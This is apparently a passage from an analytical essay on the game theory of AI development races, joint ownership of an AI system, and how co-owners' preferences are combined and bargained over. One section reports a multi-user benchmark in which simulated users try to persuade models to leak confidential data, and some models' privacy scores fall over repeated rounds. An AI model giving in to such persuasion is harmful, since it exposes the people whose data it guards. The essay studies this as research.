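Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI along the way. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round and the income is the same at either pace. By their formula, restraint then holds whenever $c$ is above 2.4, instead of 24, because a country that cheats gets only one round's head start, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round. If AGI had an 80 percent chance of arriving in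 each round, $c$ would have to exceed 19.2. The threat is therefore much weaker against a sudden breakthrough, and useless if the countries can't see each other accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, adds risks that accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

The pause-or-race model by Roussel and colleagues also covers a contest in which one state is ahead. Let $C$ be how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. With a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these stable outcomes:

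| | Both race | Mixed or uncertain | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched states | $C$ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance at equal effort | $C$ below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, laggard races | above 3.6 |

Roussel and his co-authors call the leader's predicament "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard uses the pause to catch up, cutting the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent. At $C = 2$, the leader's payoff without a joint project is 0.51 and the laggard's is 0.21. If a joint project were as safe as a mutual pause, it would be worth 1 to the two together, so they would have 0.28 to bargain over.

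Restraint becomes easier when winning matters less or when nobody is sure what it takes to win. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30 percent lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues also think that governments have come to see loss of control as more damaging since 2023, citing open letters, polls and the founding of national safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government puts $C$ as high as 1.6.

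### Two firms that can change speed

In these games, a country chooses between two paces at most. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms adjust their speeds at any moment. They wrote in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had backed pacing, and asked when profit alone would be enough to make firms pace themselves.

Each firm picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, can increase with the distance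 above the threshold. A firm that pauses after crossing the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

Before any disaster, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. If both advance together, both gain, but only at the rate $\alpha - \beta$.

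Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can pace, both moving at speed $g$, or both race. With a discount rate of $r$ and a constant hazard $\lambda$, the two paths are worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

times a firm's current annual profit, if time is in years. Racing adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to the growth of profits and exposes them to the hazard, so pacing is at least as good when

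$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. With $g = 0.5$ and $\alpha - \beta = 0.1$, tied firms do better by pacing than by racing once the effective hazard reaches 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year.

This only compares payoffs, and firms may still race when both would be better off pacing. When the effective hazard is below 0.05, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing. Above 0.05, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing also remains one until the effective hazard passes a higher cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm can't reduce the damage from the rival's progress by slowing down. It would lose the full $\alpha$ on each unit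 of capability it forgoes, whereas two firms slowing together would each lose only $\alpha - \beta$.

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the higher cutoff is 0.10. The table uses $r = 0.25$ and one hazard from each region.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Value of pacing to each firm | Value of racing to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Racing only | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.08 | Racing or pacing | 5.0 | 4.3 |
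| 0.15 | Pacing only | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In these equilibria, firms react to current capabilities and the current state of safety but not to each other's past conduct, and "only" refers to the choice between these two patterns. If firms can also respond to past conduct, permanent pacing still can't be sustained at low hazards. In the middle region, they can then use a simple threat, as in the RAND study, where they pace until someone departs from the path and then race forever. In some cases, they can make more profit by taking turns developing.

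For the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which a firm slightly ahead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival responds by pacing, both end up safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start. That loss is small, but a leader that was sure its rival would keep racing wouldn't slow down.

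Pacing also requires that safety not start too far behind. In the invented case, with a hazard of 0.08, tied firms above the threshold would pause for up to about 1.2 years to let safety catch up. If the wait were longer, they would do better to race, since they would face the danger either way. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

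More danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer at least until its rival catches up. In the deployment game, more danger has no effect on the trigger in the suicide region, because a player that holds back just lets somebody else launch.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies have models in house that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag $L$ between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival can't see the capability until it is deployed. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret for that long and build a lead of $(1-g)L$. Even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, it can't close the gap, because both firms are then at full speed.

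At low hazards no firm paces, and at or above the higher cutoff firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only up to a certain lag, at least if the hazard never rises above the higher cutoff. In the invented example, the limit from the formula is 4.3 years for a hazard of 0.08, 13 months for 0.06, and two and a half months for 0.052. A lag of a few months would therefore matter only when pacing was barely better than racing.

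The real limit is probably tighter, because the game assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. A company that used a hidden model to speed up its own research would gain from it immediately, and if the model was dangerous, using it inside the company would be dangerous too.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving access to an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. With an evaluator in place, rivals learn of a firm's progress sooner, which shortens the head start the firm could expect from cheating.

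*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can stop developing but can't start again. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so once both firms have stopped, they can enjoy their profits safely. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If the news takes too long, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

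Trust also matters, because a firm may fear that its rival is the type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can then do harm at first, because a firm loses little by continuing until it sees its rival stop. If both firms wait for that, the equilibrium in which they stop early disappears. It returns once detection is fast enough.

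This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that public knowledge was often the most dangerous kind. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and use that to judge how much risk they need to take. They choose a level of safety once and can't react to what the others chose. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms find out what their rivals are doing while there is still time to respond, which makes it worthwhile to promise to slow down. An inspection arrangement would reveal both rivals' capabilities and their actions. On capabilities, *Strategic Preemption* warns that a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

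### From restraint to joint ownership

Most of these models compare racing with restraint and leave out shared ownership. Restraint that holds can shrink the surplus from joining, just as common safety rules can. In the RAND game with $c = 10$, a joint project that avoided the danger would be worth 120 to the two countries together, 20 more than they get when both accelerate. But they would also get 120 without sharing anything if both could be relied on to keep to the baseline. Similarly, in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, at a hazard of 0.08, a project that paced both firms' systems would be worth 10 in total. Without it, the firms would get 8.7 if they expect to race and 10 if they expect to pace. Where restraint can hold on its own, a shared project has to offer something more, such as lower costs or a better system.

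A small lead that rivals know about makes the race in Armstrong's model more dangerous, and a long lag in detecting hidden progress makes pacing less dependable, so both lower the value of staying out of joint ownership. But a mechanism that keeps two separate firms to an agreed pace might not hold a partnership together. A firm that cheats on pacing gains a lead of $(1-g)L$, while a co-owner that leaves with the shared project's methods could gain much more.

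Having one owner doesn't guarantee caution either. Armstrong's lone team is perfectly safe because it has nothing to gain from haste, but a company with no rivals still wants its profits sooner. Under Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, with a hazard of 0.06 in the invented case, pacing is worth 5 to each of two rivals and racing is worth 4.8. A joint owner could race with one system and leave the other where it is, which would be worth 11.5 in total, compared with 10 for pacing both. Rivals gain less from speed because each one's progress reduces the other's profits, and joint ownership removes that restraint. This result depends on a convenient formula, but *Racing to Ruin* has a more general version. Rivals push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would, but if a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage gain from one's own, and the firms can watch each other perfectly, they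 stop at exactly the same point as the monopolist, so a merger would make nobody safer.

The result that best carries over to joint ownership comes from *Strategic Preemption*, which shows that guaranteeing the follower a large enough share of the prize closes the suicide region. In the example above, 44 percent would be enough. The paper describes this guarantee as a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to hand over part of its gains, but its payoffs also fit joint ownership. Suppose two equal owners split the prize and the cost of deployment, while each still bears the full loss from a catastrophe. Each would want to deploy once $V$ reached 112.5, which is exactly the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together and is nine times the value at which rivals would launch.

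Unequal owners would disagree about when to launch. An owner with 70 percent of the prize and the cost would want to launch at about 84. The smaller owner would want to wait until about 179, because it has as much to lose from a catastrophe but less to gain from success.

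## Can two owners agree on what one system should do?

The two unequal owners in the last example would want to launch their system at different times, but it can launch only once. They need a rule that combines their preferences into one policy, covering both the launch and every other decision the system will make.

### Fixed weights for shared beliefs

John Harsanyi supplied the standard rule in 1955. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), that a planner acting for all of them does the same, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody else is. Then the planner's own utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

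$$w^1U^1+w^2U^2$$

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later writers have proved the result in other ways.

When setting the priority weights $w^1$ and $w^2$ in a shared AI, the owners only have to agree on the ratio. With equal weights, the system in the launch example would wait until the prize reached 112.5. With three-quarters of the weight on the larger owner, it would launch at about 96. The owners also have to agree on how to measure utility, because an owner that doubles its utility scale in effect doubles its weight.

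Critch and Russell prove a version of this result for a system that acts over many steps. If the owners hold the same beliefs about how the world works, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises this sum for some fixed pair of weights. But two governments are unlikely to hold the same beliefs about something as new as advanced AI, and fixed weights can then leave both worse off than they need to be.

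### A bet on a cake

Critch shows this with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide how to divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will see a green one. Each knows what the other thinks.

They could have the robot cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could have it give the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob by his own estimate. Both prefer this to an even split, although only one of them will get any cake.

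No fixed weights produce that policy. If the robot gives Alice's utility a weight of $r$ and Bob's a weight of $1-r$, giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, giving Bob the whole cake scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. Alice therefore gets the whole cake if $r$ is above two-thirds, Bob gets it if $r$ is below one-third, and they share it in between, whatever its colour. At exactly two-thirds, giving Alice the whole cake ties with splitting it, so the robot could choose between the two by colour, but Bob would still expect no more than 20. Likewise, Alice would expect no more than 20 at exactly one-third.

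### Weights that move

Critch's theorem describes the Pareto optimal policies for owners who disagree. By step $i$, the system has seen the observations $o_{\le i}$ and taken the actions $a_{<i}$. Its policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights $w^1$ and $w^2$ for which it always picks the action $\alpha$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1,2} w^j\;\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)\;\mathbb{E}^j\big[U^j\mid o_{\le i},a_{<i},\alpha\big]$$

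The last factor is what owner $j$ expects from the action, based on its own beliefs. The two factors before it make up the owner's current weight, which is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to everything the system has observed so far. The "do" means the formula takes the system's actions as given, so an owner gets credit for predicting how the world responds but none for predicting what the system will do.

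Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the robot sees a red cake. Alice had given red a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1, so their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The robot now gives Alice the whole cake because it values that at 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for an even split and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

The proof starts from the fact that the system can toss a coin between two policies before it acts. The pairs of expected values that the owners can reach therefore form a convex set, meaning one without dents. Every point on its outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the two owners' expectations. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if it gave probability $w^1$ to a world that works as owner 1 thinks and where only owner 1's wishes count, and probability $w^2$ to the equivalent world for owner 2. It would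 revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence came in, and the revised probabilities are the shifting weights.

Small disagreements about what the system will do can add up to a large shift in the owners' weights. Suppose one owner expects the system to pass each of a series of tests with probability 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.6. Each pass multiplies the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's by 1.5, so ten passes in a row turn equal weights into about 98 to 2. Nine passes and a failure would leave them at about 91 to 9.

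Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system that works this way. A simulated agent moves around a grid with two goals. Owner 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. Owner 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery, so moves fail with probability 0.2. On firm ground, the agent set off for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 at the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row. Eight such moves would shift equal weights to about 86 to 14 in owner 1's favour.

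On slippery ground, the first move failed. Owner 1 had ruled out any failure, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover. A sensible owner would leave some room for doubt in the beliefs it gives the system.

### What the bet adds to the surplus

With equal starting weights, Alice and Bob each expect to hold 82 percent of the weight on average once the robot has seen the cake (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the weights were fixed, their expected shares would total only 100 percent.

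This could allow some of the deals that over-optimism would otherwise block. The two optimists, A and B, put their chances of winning a race at 0.8 and 0.6, and their fallbacks of 56 and 42 ruled out any fixed division of a project worth 90. Suppose each is confident because it trusts its own technical method, and the joint project will show which method works. The owners could agree that whoever is right gets three-quarters of the project and the other gets a quarter. Because each thinks it will probably get the larger share, A expects 0.8 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 22.5 = 58.5 and B expects 49.5. Both amounts exceed the fallbacks, so both owners would sign.

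This works only if the system can observe the answer. If A is confident because it thinks B's government would back down in a race, a joint project will never show whether A was right. The evidence also has to be hard to tamper with, since an owner whose share depends on how well its own method does has a motive to sabotage the other owner's method.

Some economists doubt that gains of this kind should count. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. They accept an improvement only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because it beats an even split for Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one-third. *Reservation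 of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that rests on differences in both tastes and beliefs.

The system could instead average the owners' beliefs, one of the methods that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reviews. Alice and Bob's beliefs average to an even chance of red, and a robot that used this average with equal weights would cut the cake in half.

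A bet is hard to defend as an improvement on a fixed split that the owners would have signed anyway, but the bet between A and B is much easier to defend because they would otherwise race. Suppose the method that works would also have won the race, and let $q$ be the chance that it is A's. The joint project is worth $22.5 + 45q$ to A and a race is worth $70q$, so A gains as long as $q$ is below 0.9. Similarly, B gains as long as $q$ is above 0.1, so any shared estimate between 0.1 and 0.9 justifies the deal for both.

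### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem doesn't specify the owners' starting weights, and some weights leave one owner below its fallback. In the cake example, the robot carries out the bet for any starting weight on Alice between about 18 and 82 percent, so bargaining within that range doesn't change what it does. Just above 82 percent, the robot still gives Alice a red cake but splits a green one. This policy is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob.

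Suppose Alice's fallback is 28 and Bob's is 20. Alice rejects the bet because it would give her only 27, and Bob rejects the other policy. If the robot tossed a coin between the two policies, Alice would expect 28 and Bob 22.5, so both could accept. But no choice of weights selects only that coin toss, because any weights that give the two policies equal scores also give every mixture of them the same score. Critch suggests changing the owners' utilities very slightly so that the outer edge of the set becomes curved and each pair of weights selects one point.

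Bargaining theorists have several rules for choosing the point. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, the Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. If A and B have fallbacks of 42 and 28 and divide a project worth 90, all three rules give A 52 and B 38.

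The two rules give different results when one party is more cautious. In an example from the same work, two parties divide a pie. One values a share at its size, and the other, more cautious, values it at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gives the cautious party a third of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38 percent. A cautious government would presumably argue for Kalai-Smorodinsky and a bold company for Nash, so they would also have to bargain over which rule to use.

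The owners may also care about fairness for its own sake. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side.

### Why owners might lie to the system

The theorem assumes that each owner knows the other's beliefs. A real system would have to rely on what the owners report, and the same reviewer doubted that they would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer thought an owner would have no reason to cheat, because its weight grows when its predictions come true, which gives it an interest in providing the system with an accurate model of the world.

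The cake example shows otherwise. Suppose Bob pretends to think red and green are equally likely. If the cake turns out red, the weights become 64 to 36, which is not enough for Alice to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. If the cake turns out green, Bob's weight rises to 83 percent and he gets all of it. Based on his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, up from 27, while Alice's expectation falls to 18. If both of them pretend, the weights never change and the robot always splits the cake.

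| Alice's value, Bob's value | Bob is honest | Bob pretends |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice pretends | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and when both pretend they lose everything the bet had added.

Owners can also misreport their values or bluff about their fallbacks. Models are commonly trained on people's judgments of their behaviour. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of this training that tries to maximise the average welfare of a group of people with different preferences. In the worst case, one person who overstates a preference can make the resulting policy almost worthless to the group.

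Making the training cheat-proof can greatly reduce the system's benefit to its owners. A classic theorem about voting shows that a cheat-proof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues deduce that, with $k$ people, any cheat-proof training method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is half for two owners. They propose estimating each person's values and using the median, with a margin for error. Under some extra assumptions, this leaves little to gain from lying, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and judgments grow. But it offers two owners little protection, because the median limits the effect of an extreme report by relying on an honest majority, which a pair lacks if one owner lies.

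*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes random dictatorship as its main example of a cheat-proof rule. The system picks one person at random and does what that person wants, so nobody gains by lying. In the cake example, this would be worth 15 to each owner, less than an even split. Two nuclear powers would also be very unlikely to let chance decide which of them controls a superintelligence.

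### Trading information

Bob may be so sure about the cake because he has peeked. Alice would then want to know what he saw before she settles on a policy, and Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in exchange. Bob has little reason to tell her without getting something in return. If he knows the cake is green, he gets 30 by keeping quiet and betting, while telling her would end the disagreement and leave him with perhaps an even split, worth 20. Alice should therefore be a little suspicious if Bob is keen to bet.

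Critch also considers having each owner state how its beliefs would change in response to the other's, then looking for a stable pair of beliefs. There may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear how to choose among them.

A neutral go-between could make it safer to talk. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some pairs had struck a deal, an AI model (GPT-4.1) interviewed each side in confidence and proposed new terms, which took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The group with the AI rated its satisfaction at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 in the group without it. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 cases and mostly added details about payment and transfer. Part of the difference in satisfaction may come from the attention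 of being interviewed, which the other group did not receive.

Yang and Nyarko's explanation is that secrets lose their bargaining value once a deal exists. A buyer who has already agreed a price can admit to being in a hurry without paying more. But co-owners with shifting weights would still have reason to keep secrets after signing the contract, since what Bob knows about the cake stays valuable until the robot has seen the cake. The go-between would be more useful for matters nobody is betting on, such as which uses each owner cares about most.

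AI models may be fairly good at finding out what each side wants. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system that prepared people for mediation inferred their preferences with 36 percent less error than human mediators did. For *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play a seller in a dispute with a customer and 50 untrained people to mediate. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs significantly more often than the human mediators did, but the evidence that it increased joint gains was marginal.

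### The owner who lost the bet

Once the system favors one owner, the other will want to renegotiate. To find when this would happen in their grid experiment, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each step to estimate how much reward the losing owner, Owner 2, still expected under its own beliefs. The estimate held up until the agent changed course at the ninth frame, then fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

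If new terms need both owners' consent, the loser won't get them. Whatever happens, the system still maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs the two owners now expect, so no change to the rest of its policy could make both better off. Alice has no reason to hand back half the cake. Fixed weights are more open to renegotiation, because before the robot sees the cake, Alice and Bob would both want to replace the even split with a bet. The owners could still renegotiate after a surprise that neither's stated beliefs allowed for.

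A loser that can't get new terms may break the deal. Critch and Russell concede that explicit bets will help negotiations only if the owners remain willing to uphold the contract once they know who has won. That depends on what the loser could get by leaving, and the owners can make leaving less attractive by betting less. In the deal between A and B, the loser kept a quarter of the project, worth 22.5. The owners could raise that share to just under 30 percent, worth nearly 27, and A would still prefer the deal to racing. If the loser could get more than that by leaving, any bet of this kind that both owners would sign would leave the loser better off breaking the deal.

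### Systems that already serve several people

Current AI models have trouble with much easier versions of the problem. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. The paper describes the task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Harsanyi's rule, within limits on whose requests take precedence and who may see what. The test fixes the weights in advance, so it measures whether a model can carry out a settlement that others have reached.

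In one task, simulated colleagues of different seniority gave the model instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 94.2 percent correctly when the instructions were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. In another, the models had to protect confidential data while some users tried to persuade them to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a time that suited everyone in 80.1 percent of cases, and it did worse when participants revealed only part of their availability. The 26 models tested don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

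*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a harder test of whether agents follow the higher-ranked instruction, with 853 tasks and up to 12 levels of authority. But ranking instructions by authority can't resolve a disagreement between two equal owners. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a governance choice, which no technical method can settle alone.

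The privacy result is probably the most worrying of these for joint ownership. Critch's rule requires owners to tell the system what they believe and want. A government that thought its partner could extract those secrets from the system would have one more reason to lie to the system.

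## Why do talks fail when a deal would leave both sides better off?

Secrets can prevent a joint project even before there is a shared system to lie to. Suppose the project is worth 90 to A and B together, and A would get 35 without a deal. B would get either 28 or 49, with equal chance, depending on how much B's government wants a system of its own. Only B knows which. A deal could leave both better off in either case, because even 35 and 49 add up to only 84.

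A makes one final offer. If it offers 49, B accepts regardless of its fallback, and A keeps 41. If it offers 28, B accepts half the time, which leaves A with 62, and otherwise the talks fail and A gets 35. The low offer gives A 48.5 on average, more than the 41 from the high offer, so A makes the low offer. Half the time the talks then fail, and the two sides lose the surplus of 6 that a deal would have given them.

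A is right to make the low offer whenever it sees more than a 22 percent chance that B's fallback is the lower one. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the party that makes it, so the best offer usually carries some risk of rejection.

The gamble is less tempting if B's secret is its chance of winning a race. Suppose that chance is either 0.4 or 0.7, and a race ends in catastrophe 30 percent of the time. B's fallback is still worth 28 or 49, but A's is now worth 42 or 21, because A is less likely to win against a stronger B. The low offer is worth 41.5 to A and the high one 41, so A still gambles, but by a margin of only 0.5.

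Whether talks fail also depends on who makes the offer. In the first version, B could offer A its 35 and keep 55, and the talks would never fail. Letting the side with secrets make the offer would solve the problem easily if only one side had them, but two AI developers would both have secrets.

### Why B can't just tell A

If A believed whatever fallback B announced, B would say 49 even when the truth was 28, so A has no reason to believe the announcement. Fearon proves a version of this for two states. When lying carries no penalty, the state that hears the announcement makes the same demand whatever its rival says, and the risk of war does not change. Critch expects the same problem between future owners of an AI, who might bluff to win a higher priority weight.

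In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, the statement had little effect in Berlin, where leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's chancellor hid the strength of German support for Austria, partly because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, and Britain may have delayed a stronger warning as a result.

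A claim is more believable if making it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept. To show they aren't bluffing, states mobilise troops, sign alliances or make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Fearon warns that such signals can increase the risk of war, since a threat is often convincing only because it is dangerous to make.

A signal has to meet a demanding standard to be useful. In the opening example, if A knew B's fallback and they split the surplus evenly, B would get 52 with the high fallback and 41.5 with the low one, so a successful bluff would gain B 10.5. An honest B with the high fallback gains only 3 from a deal. The signal therefore has to reduce a bluffer's payoff by more than 10.5 and an honest party's by less than 3. Demonstrating a strong unreleased model might meet this standard, because a developer without one couldn't easily fake it.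 Determination is harder for a government to demonstrate. It can order more chips and data centres to show that it would rather race than take a small share, but these also help it race.

AI developers have private information about what their unreleased models can do, how they trained them, how much computing power they can get and how worried they are about safety. They have reasons both to exaggerate their strength and to conceal it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, most Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army. Russia saw no need for real concessions. Japan would presumably have lost some of its advantage by explaining to the Russians why they were wrong, and an AI developer with a secret training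 method would have the same difficulty.

### When there may be no surplus

In the opening example, both sides know a deal is worthwhile. They could avoid failure by agreeing in advance that B gets 49 and A gets 41, whatever B's secret is. No such rule works if they can't be sure a deal is worthwhile.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows its own valuation of the object but only a range of possible valuations for the other. The two ranges overlap, so the buyer may or may not value the object more. They prove that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more, if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider puts in money. The proof covers every procedure because a coordinator who asked both traders for their true valuations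 could reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game, so it is enough to show that no coordinator can succeed.

The theorem also applies to joint ownership if both parties know what the project is worth but not each other's fallback. Suppose the project is worth 90 and each fallback is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 65. A deal would then create a surplus half the time. A party that overstates its fallback gets better terms but risks losing the deal. A scheme that makes honesty the best choice and still completes every worthwhile deal would have to give each party, on average, as much as the entire surplus, or twice the surplus in total. An outsider would have to cover the difference, which averages about 6.7.

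Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme produces a deal only when the surplus is at least 10. The parties sign 28 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, but they still get 84 percent of the possible gains because the deals they miss are the ones with the smallest gains. They can achieve this without a mediator. Each names the least it will accept, and if the two demands total 90 or less, they sign and split what is left over. In equilibrium, both overstate their minimum, so a party with a fallback of 25 asks for 35, and one with a fallback of 45 asks for about 48.

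An equal split that the parties could only accept or reject would do almost as well, getting them 75 percent of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. For joint ownership, that condition holds when the parties' median fallbacks add up to less than the project is worth. A simple proposal may therefore be better than months of haggling.

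The theorem has exceptions, but few of them help here. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) recounts that the losses fade as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but advanced AI has only a handful of serious contenders. The paper also drops the assumption that a trader's wealth has no effect on how much it values the object, and finds that full efficiency is possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly. That condition probably fails when the private information decides who wins a race.

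Removing the doubt about the surplus is a more promising way out. If both parties learned that racing was so dangerous that neither fallback could exceed 45, an equal split would always succeed. Evidence of danger would then both enlarge the surplus and make secrets less of an obstacle.

### Can owners divide control of one system?

Talks can also fail because the parties can't divide what they're disputing. If there are only two possible outcomes, each may leave one side worse off than fighting would. Fearon's example is a throne, which only one prince can occupy. But he doubts that such problems explain many wars, because states can usually pay the loser, bring other issues into the deal, draw lots or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Fearon mostly blames domestic politics when states don't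 compromise in these ways. For example, two princes could in theory have alternated as king of Spain, but their subjects would hardly have accepted it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies these ideas to AI and agrees that indivisibility is the less convincing explanation. It argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

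In theory, control of an AI is easier to divide than a throne, because the owners can set Critch's priority weights as finely as they like. Some choices still can't be divided, such as which country hosts the computers, but the owners can trade these against each other. For example, one could host the system and the other could get a veto over its launch.

Even if only one party could control the system, drawing lots would be better than racing. With agreed odds of 0.6 and 0.4 and the risks of catastrophe given earlier, the chances are as follows.

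| | A controls the system | B controls the system | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Joint project, then a 60–40 lottery | 54% | 36% | 10% |

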